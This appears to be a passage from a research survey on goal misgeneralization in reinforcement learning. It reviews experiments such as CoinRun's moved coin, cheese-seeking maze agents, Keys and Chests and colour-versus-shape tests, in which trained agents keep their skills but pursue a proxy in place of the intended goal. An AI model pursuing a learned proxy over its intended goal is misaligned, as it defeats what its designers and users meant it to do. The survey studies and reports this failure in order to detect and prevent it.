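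The training environments have to differ in how reliably the lamp indicates the cheese's location. If they differ only in how common red lamps are, the lamp is correct 95% of the time in each, so its relationship with the cheese's location looks invariant. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a variable is constant throughout training, a representation that includes it can pass every test there and still fail when the variable changes. They find that one training environment isn't enough to separate causes from other features. Their guarantees also assume that each observation identifies its state, and that the environments differ only in variables that don't influence reward, even indirectly.

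The method can work very well when these conditions hold. In one test, a variable x₃ copied the previous value of x₂ with some noise and had no influence on the other variables. With data from three environments, the algorithm kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped x₃. Its predictions had no generalization error when the researchers set x₃ to new values, whereas the error of a predictor that gave x₃ any weight could grow without limit. But this version handles only linear relationships, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

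*Invariant risk minimization* extends the idea to neural networks by searching for a representation on which the same simple classifier is optimal in every training environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that, for classification in a linear model, the method succeeds if there are more training environments than dimensions of irrelevant features, and otherwise relies on irrelevant features. This condition is demanding for images, whose backgrounds can vary in thousands of ways. In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that is nearly optimal for the training objective and nearly identical to the ideal one on training data, yet has almost zero accuracy once the associations reverse. Like the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this result shows what training fails to exclude, but not how often training produces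 it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) find that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can generalize worse than ordinary training.

Ye and colleagues' benchmark is consistent with these warnings. On digits whose colours predict the label in training but are misleading in testing, invariant risk minimization raised accuracy from 30% to 60%. On photographs of faces, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 85%. None of the 15 methods they tested consistently beat ordinary training under both diversity and correlation shifts.

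Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated bodies of two shapes, one blue in 95% of episodes and the other green in 95%. Methods that force features to be statistically independent can't separate colour from shape here, because the two are associated. Their method requires independence only after conditioning on the previous time step and action. It raised average returns under changed associations by 77%, without further training. Colour here is a cue to how the body moves, so an agent misled by it applies the wrong controls and has no rival object to pursue. The results are therefore better evidence about capability failure than about goal misgeneralization.

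A simpler remedy is to hide the misleading features. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of CartPole with eight extra inputs that indicate the best action in training but become noise in testing. The robust agent receives only the four physical variables. This works well, but it requires the designer to know in advance which features to remove.

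## When one shift can be described as another

The same change to an environment can be described as two different kinds of shift, depending on what the state includes. The choice of description doesn't affect whether the change decouples the goal from its proxy, as long as the agent's observations and each policy's returns are the same under both descriptions.

### The moved coin

In CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents mostly ignored it.

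Moving the coin is a start-state shift if the underlying state includes the coin's position. If only the context includes it, reaching the same place in the level earns a reward of 10 in one context and nothing in another, so the move changes the reward function. The convention of keeping the reward function fixed requires the first description.

Researchers use the second kind of description. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests agents in a grid of four rooms where the context sets the locations of the goal, a mine and the walls. The paper treats the walls as affecting transitions but not reward, so a new wall layout is a dynamics shift. A new goal location would change the reward.

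The moved coin is on the screen under either description, and an agent that looked for it could have found it. Calling the move a change of reward obscures this and makes the agent's failure seem more excusable, as if the designers had changed the task without giving the agent any sign of it.

### A partner with a hidden strategy

Shah and colleagues replaced their agent's helpful partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. This changed how the environment responds, so it is a dynamics shift. We can also describe it as a start-state shift if we make each partner's type, "expert" or "anti-expert", a hidden part of the initial state. A single transition function then moves each partner according to its type, and the replacement changes only how often each type occurs.

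The second description shows more clearly what the agent could have known. The agent can't see the partner's type, so even an agent with the right goal might follow a bad partner at first. In the intended behaviour that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent follows the anti-expert to two spheres, receives a penalty at the second, and then explores for itself. The evidence for a wrong goal is therefore that the agent kept following its partner after the penalties began.

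### Turning dynamics into start states

The same method works for any change in dynamics. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, call it state augmentation. If a parameter θ determines the transition function T_θ, one adds θ to the state and defines

T_universal((s, θ), a) = (s', θ), with s' drawn from T_θ(s, a).

The universal function reads θ and applies the matching dynamics. Different values of θ are now different starting states under one set of dynamics.

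In the example of the long way to A, θ could be "short" or "long". Training episodes that began at S now begin at (S, short), and deployment episodes begin at (S, long). This is consistent with the earlier result that covering every state in training protects against start-state shifts. Covering every original state didn't help in this example because augmentation doubles the number of states, and training never included (S, long).

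The definition of a CMDP that Kirk and colleagues use already makes the context part of the full state, so every change in the context distribution is formally a change in where episodes start. Likewise, an observation shift becomes a start-state shift if the colour of the paint is part of the state.

Adding a blank state at the start of every episode also turns a start-state shift into a dynamics shift. Any action in the blank state leads to one of the old starting states, with the old probabilities, so changing those probabilities now changes the transition function. Every return is multiplied by γ, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

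### Randomness within and between problems

Irpan and Song say that the line between randomness within a problem and randomness between problems "may be subjective". In some simulated robot tasks, for example, everything is deterministic except the starting position, which depends on a random seed. One can treat such a task as a single problem with random starts, or as a family of deterministic problems with one seed each. What counts as memorisation depends on where one draws the line. It could mean that an agent does well on the seeds it trained on and fails on others, or that it does well on every seed of one environment and fails in a similar environment.

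*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows how to move all the randomness in a problem into its initial state. Each state s is replaced with (s, p₁, p₂, …), where the p's are random numbers drawn before the episode begins. Each step uses up one of these numbers to determine the next state, so the transitions are deterministic. The policy still sees only s, so every policy has the same value as before.

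The lever in the earlier example is equally likely to open the left door, worth 1 under the goal, or the right door, worth 1 under the proxy. Under both rewards, the lever is better on average than the button worth 0.4, so goal and proxy are coupled. Drawing the random number in advance makes no difference if the mouse can't see it. A mouse that could see it would pull the lever only when the left door was going to open, press the button otherwise, and average 0.7 under the goal.

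Treating each random number as a separate context would also change the answer. In the context where the left door will open, the button is better under the proxy and the lever is better under the goal, and in the other context the reverse is true. Both contexts are distinguishing, although the original problem was not. Kirk and colleagues avoid this by not treating the random seed of a stochastic environment as a context.

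### One policy for every context

Irpan and Song propose the *principle of unchanged optimality* for tests of generalization, which says that a single policy should be optimal in every training and test context. Image classification normally satisfies this principle, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after its brightness changes. A reinforcement learning benchmark can violate it if the right action depends on something the agent can't see.

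Their example is hidden gravity. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes the positions and velocities of its joints, but it can't tell from one such observation how strong gravity is. If weak and strong gravity require different actions, no policy that uses only the current observation can be optimal under both.

How much this lowers performance depends on which feature is hidden. Benad and colleagues classify gravity as an *overlapping* context, meaning that one policy can do well across its values without knowing which applies. Reversed controls are *non-overlapping*, because every policy without memory or access to the context does substantially worse than the best possible in at least one context.

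The six-cell corridor shows the difference that information makes. The mouse starts in cell 1, the cheese is in cell 3, and the mouse can see both positions. In some episodes, its controls are reversed.

| Policy | Return with normal controls | Return with reversed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sees whether the controls are reversed | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Tries "right" and switches if it moves the wrong way | 0.81 | 0.656 |
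| Always chooses "right" | 0.81 | 0 |

With reversed controls, the last mouse runs straight to cell 0 and stays there because it is taking the actions that had always led to the cheese. An observer might wrongly conclude that it is pursuing the left end of the corridor. A poor test score can therefore come from missing information rather than from pursuing a proxy, even when the behaviour looks purposeful.

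The principle always holds if the policy can see the context, as in the main theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If the context is hidden, memory can help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), which treats differences between patients as a hidden context, notes that the best policy generally depends on the history of the episode. But memory doesn't always restore the principle, since the second mouse in the table still loses 0.154 while finding out which way its controls work. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites a proof that learning an optimal policy for each context is impossible for some families of contexts, and studies average performance instead.

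A hidden context can also cause failure when only its frequency changes. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads where ice is hard to spot. If training includes far more ice than real roads do, the car learns to drive slowly even in fair weather. This is sensible when ice is as common as it was in training, but too cautious at deployment.

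A mouse that can't see whether the cheese is in cell 0 or cell 3 faces the same problem. Going right first is best if the probability that the cheese is in cell 0 is below about a third. Suppose that probability is 0.1 in training and 0.9 at deployment. A mouse that learned to go right first then averages 0.612 at deployment, while going left first would average 0.876. It pursues the cheese throughout but could easily be mistaken for a mouse that prefers the right. Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often each value of the hidden parameter occurs has no such effect once the agent's history reveals that parameter, provided the same values are possible in training and deployment.

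### Information that training didn't supply

An agent that can see everything relevant may still not have learned how to interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the otters' correct location. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so relying on the map is optimal there. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows in new zoos.

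In an *epistemic POMDP*, the agent doesn't know which environment it will face, because a limited set of training contexts is consistent with many possible environments. The environment for each test episode is drawn from the agent's posterior, the probabilities that remain after training, and the agent isn't told which one was drawn. This uncertainty does no harm if one policy is optimal in all the possible environments. However, a policy that is optimal in many but not all of them can still do badly.

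Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent guesses what is in a picture and loses a point for every wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to give the same answer each time it saw a picture, so when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. An agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did better on new pictures, though both performed equally well in training. Ghosh and colleagues also trained linked groups of policies on overlapping samples of levels, which raised test scores in three of four Procgen games. Two of these games, Maze and Heist, are ones that Langosco and colleagues adapted for some of their experiments on goals. The test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so agents can lose reward in these games without any shift that separates a goal from a proxy.

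The environments in the posterior can also differ in their rewards, with cheese rewarded in some and corners in others. In this sense, goal misgeneralization also involves missing information. But uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself explain why a mouse would ignore the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in cell 0, the usual corner is cell 5, and the two rewards are equally likely. Going to the cheese and then the corner has an expected return of 0.716, compared with 0.522 for the opposite order. A mouse that runs to cell 5 and stays there is acting as if it were certain that the corner is rewarded.

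### What a new description can't change

A rewriting of a context is *faithful* if it pairs every policy in the old description with one in the new, leaves no policy in the new description unpaired, and gives paired policies the same goal return and the same proxy return. Proxy-optimal policies are then paired with proxy-optimal policies, and goal-optimal policies with goal-optimal policies. If every proxy-optimal policy is goal-optimal in one description, the same is true in the other, so a faithful rewriting can't change whether a context is distinguishing. If every context is rewritten faithfully and keeps its probability, then α and β, the shares of distinguishing contexts in training and at deployment, also stay the same.

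Both descriptions of the moved coin pass this test, because the agent sees the same screen and earns the same reward for the same behaviour. Both descriptions of the bad partner also pass if the partner's type stays hidden. The blank opening state passes with a small adjustment, since multiplying all returns by γ changes the size of regrets but not which policies are optimal. Showing the mouse the lever's random number fails, because it makes new policies available.

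Within a single context, revealing the *context* to the agent doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the context is the same in every episode. When the mouse's controls are reversed, for example, its best route to the cheese is the same with or without a sign that they are reversed. The sign does let one policy do well whether or not the controls are reversed. An agent with the right goal can therefore fail in a distinguishing context because it lacks information. Subtracting irreducible regret guards against mistaking such a failure for pursuit of a proxy.

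### What the labels are still good for

The four labels are useful for deciding what to vary in training. Calling the long way to A a start-state shift is formally correct, but it could lead someone to start the mouse in more squares, when training lacks mazes with a different route. Calling it a dynamics shift identifies the part of the simulator that needs to change.

They also indicate how hard that change will be. Kirk and colleagues note that rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A designer may not be able to control even object positions if the program accepts only a random seed. Choosing another seed might move the coin, but it would also change the rest of the level.

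Separating a goal from its proxy depends on whether the two features can vary independently. Kirk and colleagues point out that if training always links two factors, the agent can't learn that they can vary independently. More CoinRun levels wouldn't help if the coin were at the right-hand end of every level. The designer has to be able to move the coin without moving the end of the level.

A designer who controls a context variable in training may be unable to control or even measure it at deployment. The designer of a simulated robot can set the floor's friction and include its value in the policy's input, but that value may not be available on a real floor. Similarly, designers can choose which partners an agent trains with, but often not which ones it will meet later. Biedenkapp separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from those that the agent's behaviour affects,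 such as its battery charge. A designer can choose the starting charge, but how quickly it falls depends partly on what the agent has learned to do.

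## Experiments that move objects or change their numbers

Three of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization changed only the starting positions or numbers of objects. Langosco and colleagues moved a coin, moved a piece of cheese, and reversed the ratio of keys to chests. In each case, the trained agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

All three games come from Procgen. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Unless they state otherwise, each agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

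### The moved coin

In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running there when the coin was somewhere else. To find out how much variety prevents this, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on. They counted goal misgeneralization when an agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end of the level.

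Placing the object randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much less common, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

An agent that runs to the end can also hit the coin by accident, just as the corridor mouse eats the cheese in cell 3 on its way to cell 5. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one. They mostly moved right, but seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

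PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides learning but doesn't choose actions. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

Shah and colleagues replicated the main result, then widened the range of coin positions instead of mixing in fully random ones. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. But this doesn't show that the agent had stopped trying to move right. The agent starts at the left end, so running right and picking up any coin on the way works wherever the coin is. Starting the agent in the middle with the coin to its left would be a better test.

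The moved coin has since become a standard challenge. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported in *CoinRun* that their agent ACE solves it. They presented this as evidence that an agent can correctly extend an underdefined goal to new situations.

### Cheese near the corner

Mazes are a harder test, because a mouse that heads for one corner may never pass the cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained mice with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mice did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

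This is surprising at first, because even a small region makes the exact corner a poor guide to where the cheese is. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 5 × 5 region, it is away from the corner in 24 mazes out of 25, so a mouse that ran to the corner and stopped there would usually miss it. But a mouse that ran to the upper right and *then* looked for cheese would do well in every training maze. Widening the region therefore rules out the simplest proxy, but a slightly more complicated one still works almost as well as before.

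Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a mouse trained with a 5 × 5 region. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, forcing the mouse to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
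- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, so nearby cheese attracted the mouse even when walls made the route long. The same network pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and occasionally reached neither, so it may not have learned a single goal.

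Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a different maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The network evidently represents where the cheese is, although the mouse sometimes runs past it.

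### More keys than chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses up one for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

The agent often detoured to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and stayed there for the rest of the episode with chests still unopened.

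Keys were an imperfect proxy even in training, unlike the end of a CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because an agent would score on it more often than on the intended goal. A detour for keys also usually loses less reward than missing a coin. With their discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5%. The agent loses a chest's whole value only if it never opens the chest.

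### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of random coins between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied much smaller shares in three gridworlds based on the earlier games. Each is a 13 × 13 maze with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees a grid of yes-or-no entries instead of a picture.

Each game had two level generators. The first made levels where the goal and proxy favour much the same behaviour, and the second made mostly distinguishing levels. A share α of training levels came from the second generator, with α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison. All test levels came from the second generator.

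Ordinary training, called *domain randomization*, keeps drawing new levels from this fixed mixture. The table's last column shows roughly how large α had to be for this training to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on the same square | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
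| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these thresholds, agents still did well in levels where the goal and proxy agreed. In levels where the two differed, they earned little reward but scored highly on the proxy by reaching the corner or the dish, or by carrying more keys than they could use. This is good evidence that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skills.

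The figure for Cheese on a Dish depends on how the observation encodes the two objects. Cheese and dish would otherwise play symmetrical roles, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in only one, which gives the network a slight bias towards following the dish. When they used one channel for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α. Adding channels for the dish made training much more likely to fail.

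Longer training helped a little. At α = 0.1% in the same game, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training reduced misgeneralization less than 200 million steps of most of the alternatives below.

### Training on high-regret levels

Theorem 2 shows that minimising worst-case regret is safe in the ideal case. Practical methods approximate this minimisation by training on levels where the agent's regret seems high. If the agent ignores the cheese, these high-regret levels should be distinguishing levels.

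Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the agent's starting position, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

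Both methods require a value for the best possible return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other computes the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in these small mazes but wouldn't be in most real applications.

The regret-based methods were generally robust at lower shares than ordinary training was. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them were robust at α = 1%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact maximum, was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. If each of the 256 parallel environments gets a new level in every round of generation, a 200-million-step run generates about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 would come from the distinguishing generator at the lowest α. ACCEL can work with so few because it fills its buffer with variations on them.

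This robustness takes more computing time. In the two cheese games, a run with either regret-based method took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. The agents also weren't perfectly robust. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents fetched it from most squares but failed to fetch it from others.

#### When the estimate of regret is wrong

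In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's best return so far. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero. High returns are hard to achieve by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimator tends to miss the levels that matter. ACCEL's ability to multiply levels then seems to have hurt its performance, because it multiplied the wrong ones.

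Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't require knowing the maximum return, but it failed more completely. In Cheese in the Corner, usually about 80% of the buffer was mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents didn't learn to perform well even in ordinary levels.

#### No distinguishing levels in the original mixture

At α = 0, the main version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version whose last edit could move the cheese to a random square, or switch whether keys or chests were scarce. This version could fill its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

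The agent did train on distinguishing levels in this case, but they came from the editor instead of the original generator.

### Comparing 2% with 10%

The 2% from CoinRun and the 10% from two of the gridworlds are not estimates of the same constant. The 2% is the smallest positive share that Langosco and colleagues tested, not a threshold, so a smaller share might also have helped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as preventing goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues reported only that goal generalization was "greatly improved". The 10% is approximate, and was the largest share tested short of 100%.

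The games also differ in how much the agent's behaviour has to change. A CoinRun agent can keep running right and learn to pick up coins on the way, but a mouse that has learned to run to the corner has to abandon its route. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse already searches the whole maze and only has to follow a different object, which may be why 1% was enough despite the bias towards the dish.

The same share of levels also does not always give the agent the same amount of experience. In CoinRun, 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and the agent can encounter each one many times. In Cheese in the Corner, 10% is roughly 156,000 levels by the calculation above, and the mouse encounters most of them only briefly.

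Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect a constant either. It compares α with how far training falls short of the optimum, which depends on the game, the algorithm and the length of training. The results for Cheese on a Dish are consistent with this, since both the number of channels and the amount of training affected how rare distinguishing levels could be.

### Asking a mentor for help

Even when training can't include levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, an agent might notice at deployment that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, and its mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

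In the first method, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain what to do, for instance when its most likely action had a low probability. Over 1,000 levels, this improved performance even when requests were rare. But most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image.

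Asking the mentor for help at random moments worked about as well as using the detector, and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because more of them came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better a strategy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. These policies decided when to ask for help, and they outperformed every other method. One policy received the image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Another received only the agent's internal features. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% when it wasn't) and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The researchers conclude that the agent's features may not represent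 the coin at all.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. However, its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, so the results are more relevant to lost skill than to wrong goals.

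### Position, appearance and training history

The moved coin and the moved cheese are fairly clean tests of a start-state shift, because the reward stays correct, actions have the same effects, and each object looks the same. The failures therefore can't be due to a badly specified reward or unfamiliar physics.

These experiments don't show why the agent learned the proxy. Both test whether the agent goes to a place or an object, and places may be easier for a network to learn. The network may also barely detect the object. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels, and a CoinRun agent can succeed in training without detecting it. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied had to find cheese within a 5 × 5 region, so representing the cheese was useful. This may explain why its network tracked the cheese while the CoinRun agent's features apparently didn't track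 the coin. If so, two agents can run past their targets for different reasons.

Keys and Chests is a less clean test because it changes the numbers of two objects at once, and therefore how often the agent can earn reward. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also changes two things at once. It trains agents to reach a goal that is always in the top right corner of a grid, past lava that never moves, and then moves both the goal and the lava. An agent that fails might be pursuing the corner, or might not know how to get around lava in a new place. The study uses decision-tree policies, which people can read, to help detect misgeneralization.

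Placing objects at random in training removes the advantage of position. Langosco and colleagues did this in their yellow-line maze, and Brown and Young did it on a much larger scale. They trained 298 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they scored every object and used the scores to predict choices in held-out pairs, with about 90% accuracy. The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training required this.

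Agents trained on one goal object and then on another continued to value features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so individual comparisons are uncertain, but the pattern held across many sequences. An agent's most recent training levels therefore aren't always enough to predict which object it will pursue when a new one appears.

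## Experiments that change appearance or background

When the appearance of things changed, agents in some mazes navigated competently to the wrong object. In most experiments that changed only the background, lighting or contrast, agents simply played worse. The best-studied case shows that agents trained in the same way can learn different proxies.

### The yellow line

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line first. Position can't explain this choice, because the line had no usual place in training.

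The test combined an observation shift, painting the line red, with a start-state shift, adding a gem. Only the gem gave the agent a competing object to pursue.

It is also unclear which choice is the mistake. In CoinRun, a coin is still a coin wherever it is placed, so the training reward determines what the agent should do. In this experiment, training rewarded reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than gems.

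The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) also found that, in a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They therefore consider the original result relatively weak.

A rough calculation suggests that disappearing lines don't fully explain the result. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent goes to whichever one it can see, or to either at random if it sees neither. An agent that always preferred lines would then reach the gem first about 45% of the time, an agent with no preference about 65%, and an agent that always preferred gems about 85%. The reported 89% is closest to the last figure.

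### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze to remove these differences. Every maze was 5 × 5, so the objects were large enough for their shapes to be visible, and the objects had pure colours. There were no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

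Most experiments used 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent was then tested on the same 1,000 levels. The measure of skill was average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

Mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object showed how often agents reach an object by accident. Agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of episodes may therefore be pursuing that object every time.

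Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, most agents kept their skills, but many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had only learned to look for yellow, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one. When the line was blue, some agents lost their skills.

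### Seeing yellow through one channel

The proposed explanation is that the agents don't see yellow as a colour of its own. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. The table shows which objects stand out in each channel against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
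|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, both objects are equally bright in the green channel, and the agent may go to the line, perhaps because of its shape. The same agent can therefore seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

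This alone doesn't explain why a red line and a green line gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds contributed, because their colours are unevenly distributed across the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar.

The researchers then tested the explanation more directly. An agent that chooses a green line over a red one probably relies on the green channel, so it should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference did predict the second, but it accounted for just over half of the variation (R² = 0.56), which was less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

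Another result is harder to explain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because such a line appears only in the red channel. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so under the channel explanation the agents should prefer the line only if shape breaks the tie, which it evidently didn't for many of them.

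### When shape matters more

Brown and Young found that their maze agents usually preferred shape over colour, the reverse of the original result. But this depended on the training object. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

They fitted a model to all their agents to estimate how strongly each feature drives generalization. Crosses scored 8.9, plus signs and rings 6.1, and diamonds 3.5. Blue scored 4.8 and red 4.5, but black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, scored only 1.6. Which feature the agents follow seems to depend on the particular colour, shape and surroundings, so a general rule that they follow colour, or that they follow shape, would miss most of this variation.

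Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the type of image-processing network they used, but Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used networks of this general type. The difference in results might come from the details of the architecture. Low resolution may have hidden shapes in the original maze, but it can't explain the results from the simplified maze, where the shapes were visible.

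### Different seeds, different proxies

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. A white line is visible in all three channels, so the agents can detect it in more ways.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when each line was visible in only one channel. Chance variation between episodes is unlikely to produce a strong preference over 1,000 levels, although a search through this many measurements will find some oddities. The researchers dismissed one agent's circular preferences as almost certainly a statistical artefact. If one capable agent in 512 strongly prefers the gem, a researcher who trains five agents has about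 a 1% chance of seeing that preference.

This variation limits what an experiment can show about the cause of a proxy. The agents in each experiment had the same reward and training procedure and faced the same shift, yet some pursued one object and some the other. The shift therefore can't have given them their proxies. Training had already determined how each agent would respond, and the shift revealed the differences.

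An experiment can still support a claim about frequency, such as "most agents trained in this way pursue the gem after this shift", but the relevant sample size is the number of agents. Testing one agent in thousands of mazes gives a precise estimate of that agent's preference but very little information about other agents' preferences. Even if all five agents tested choose the gem, the true share of agents that would do so could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level.

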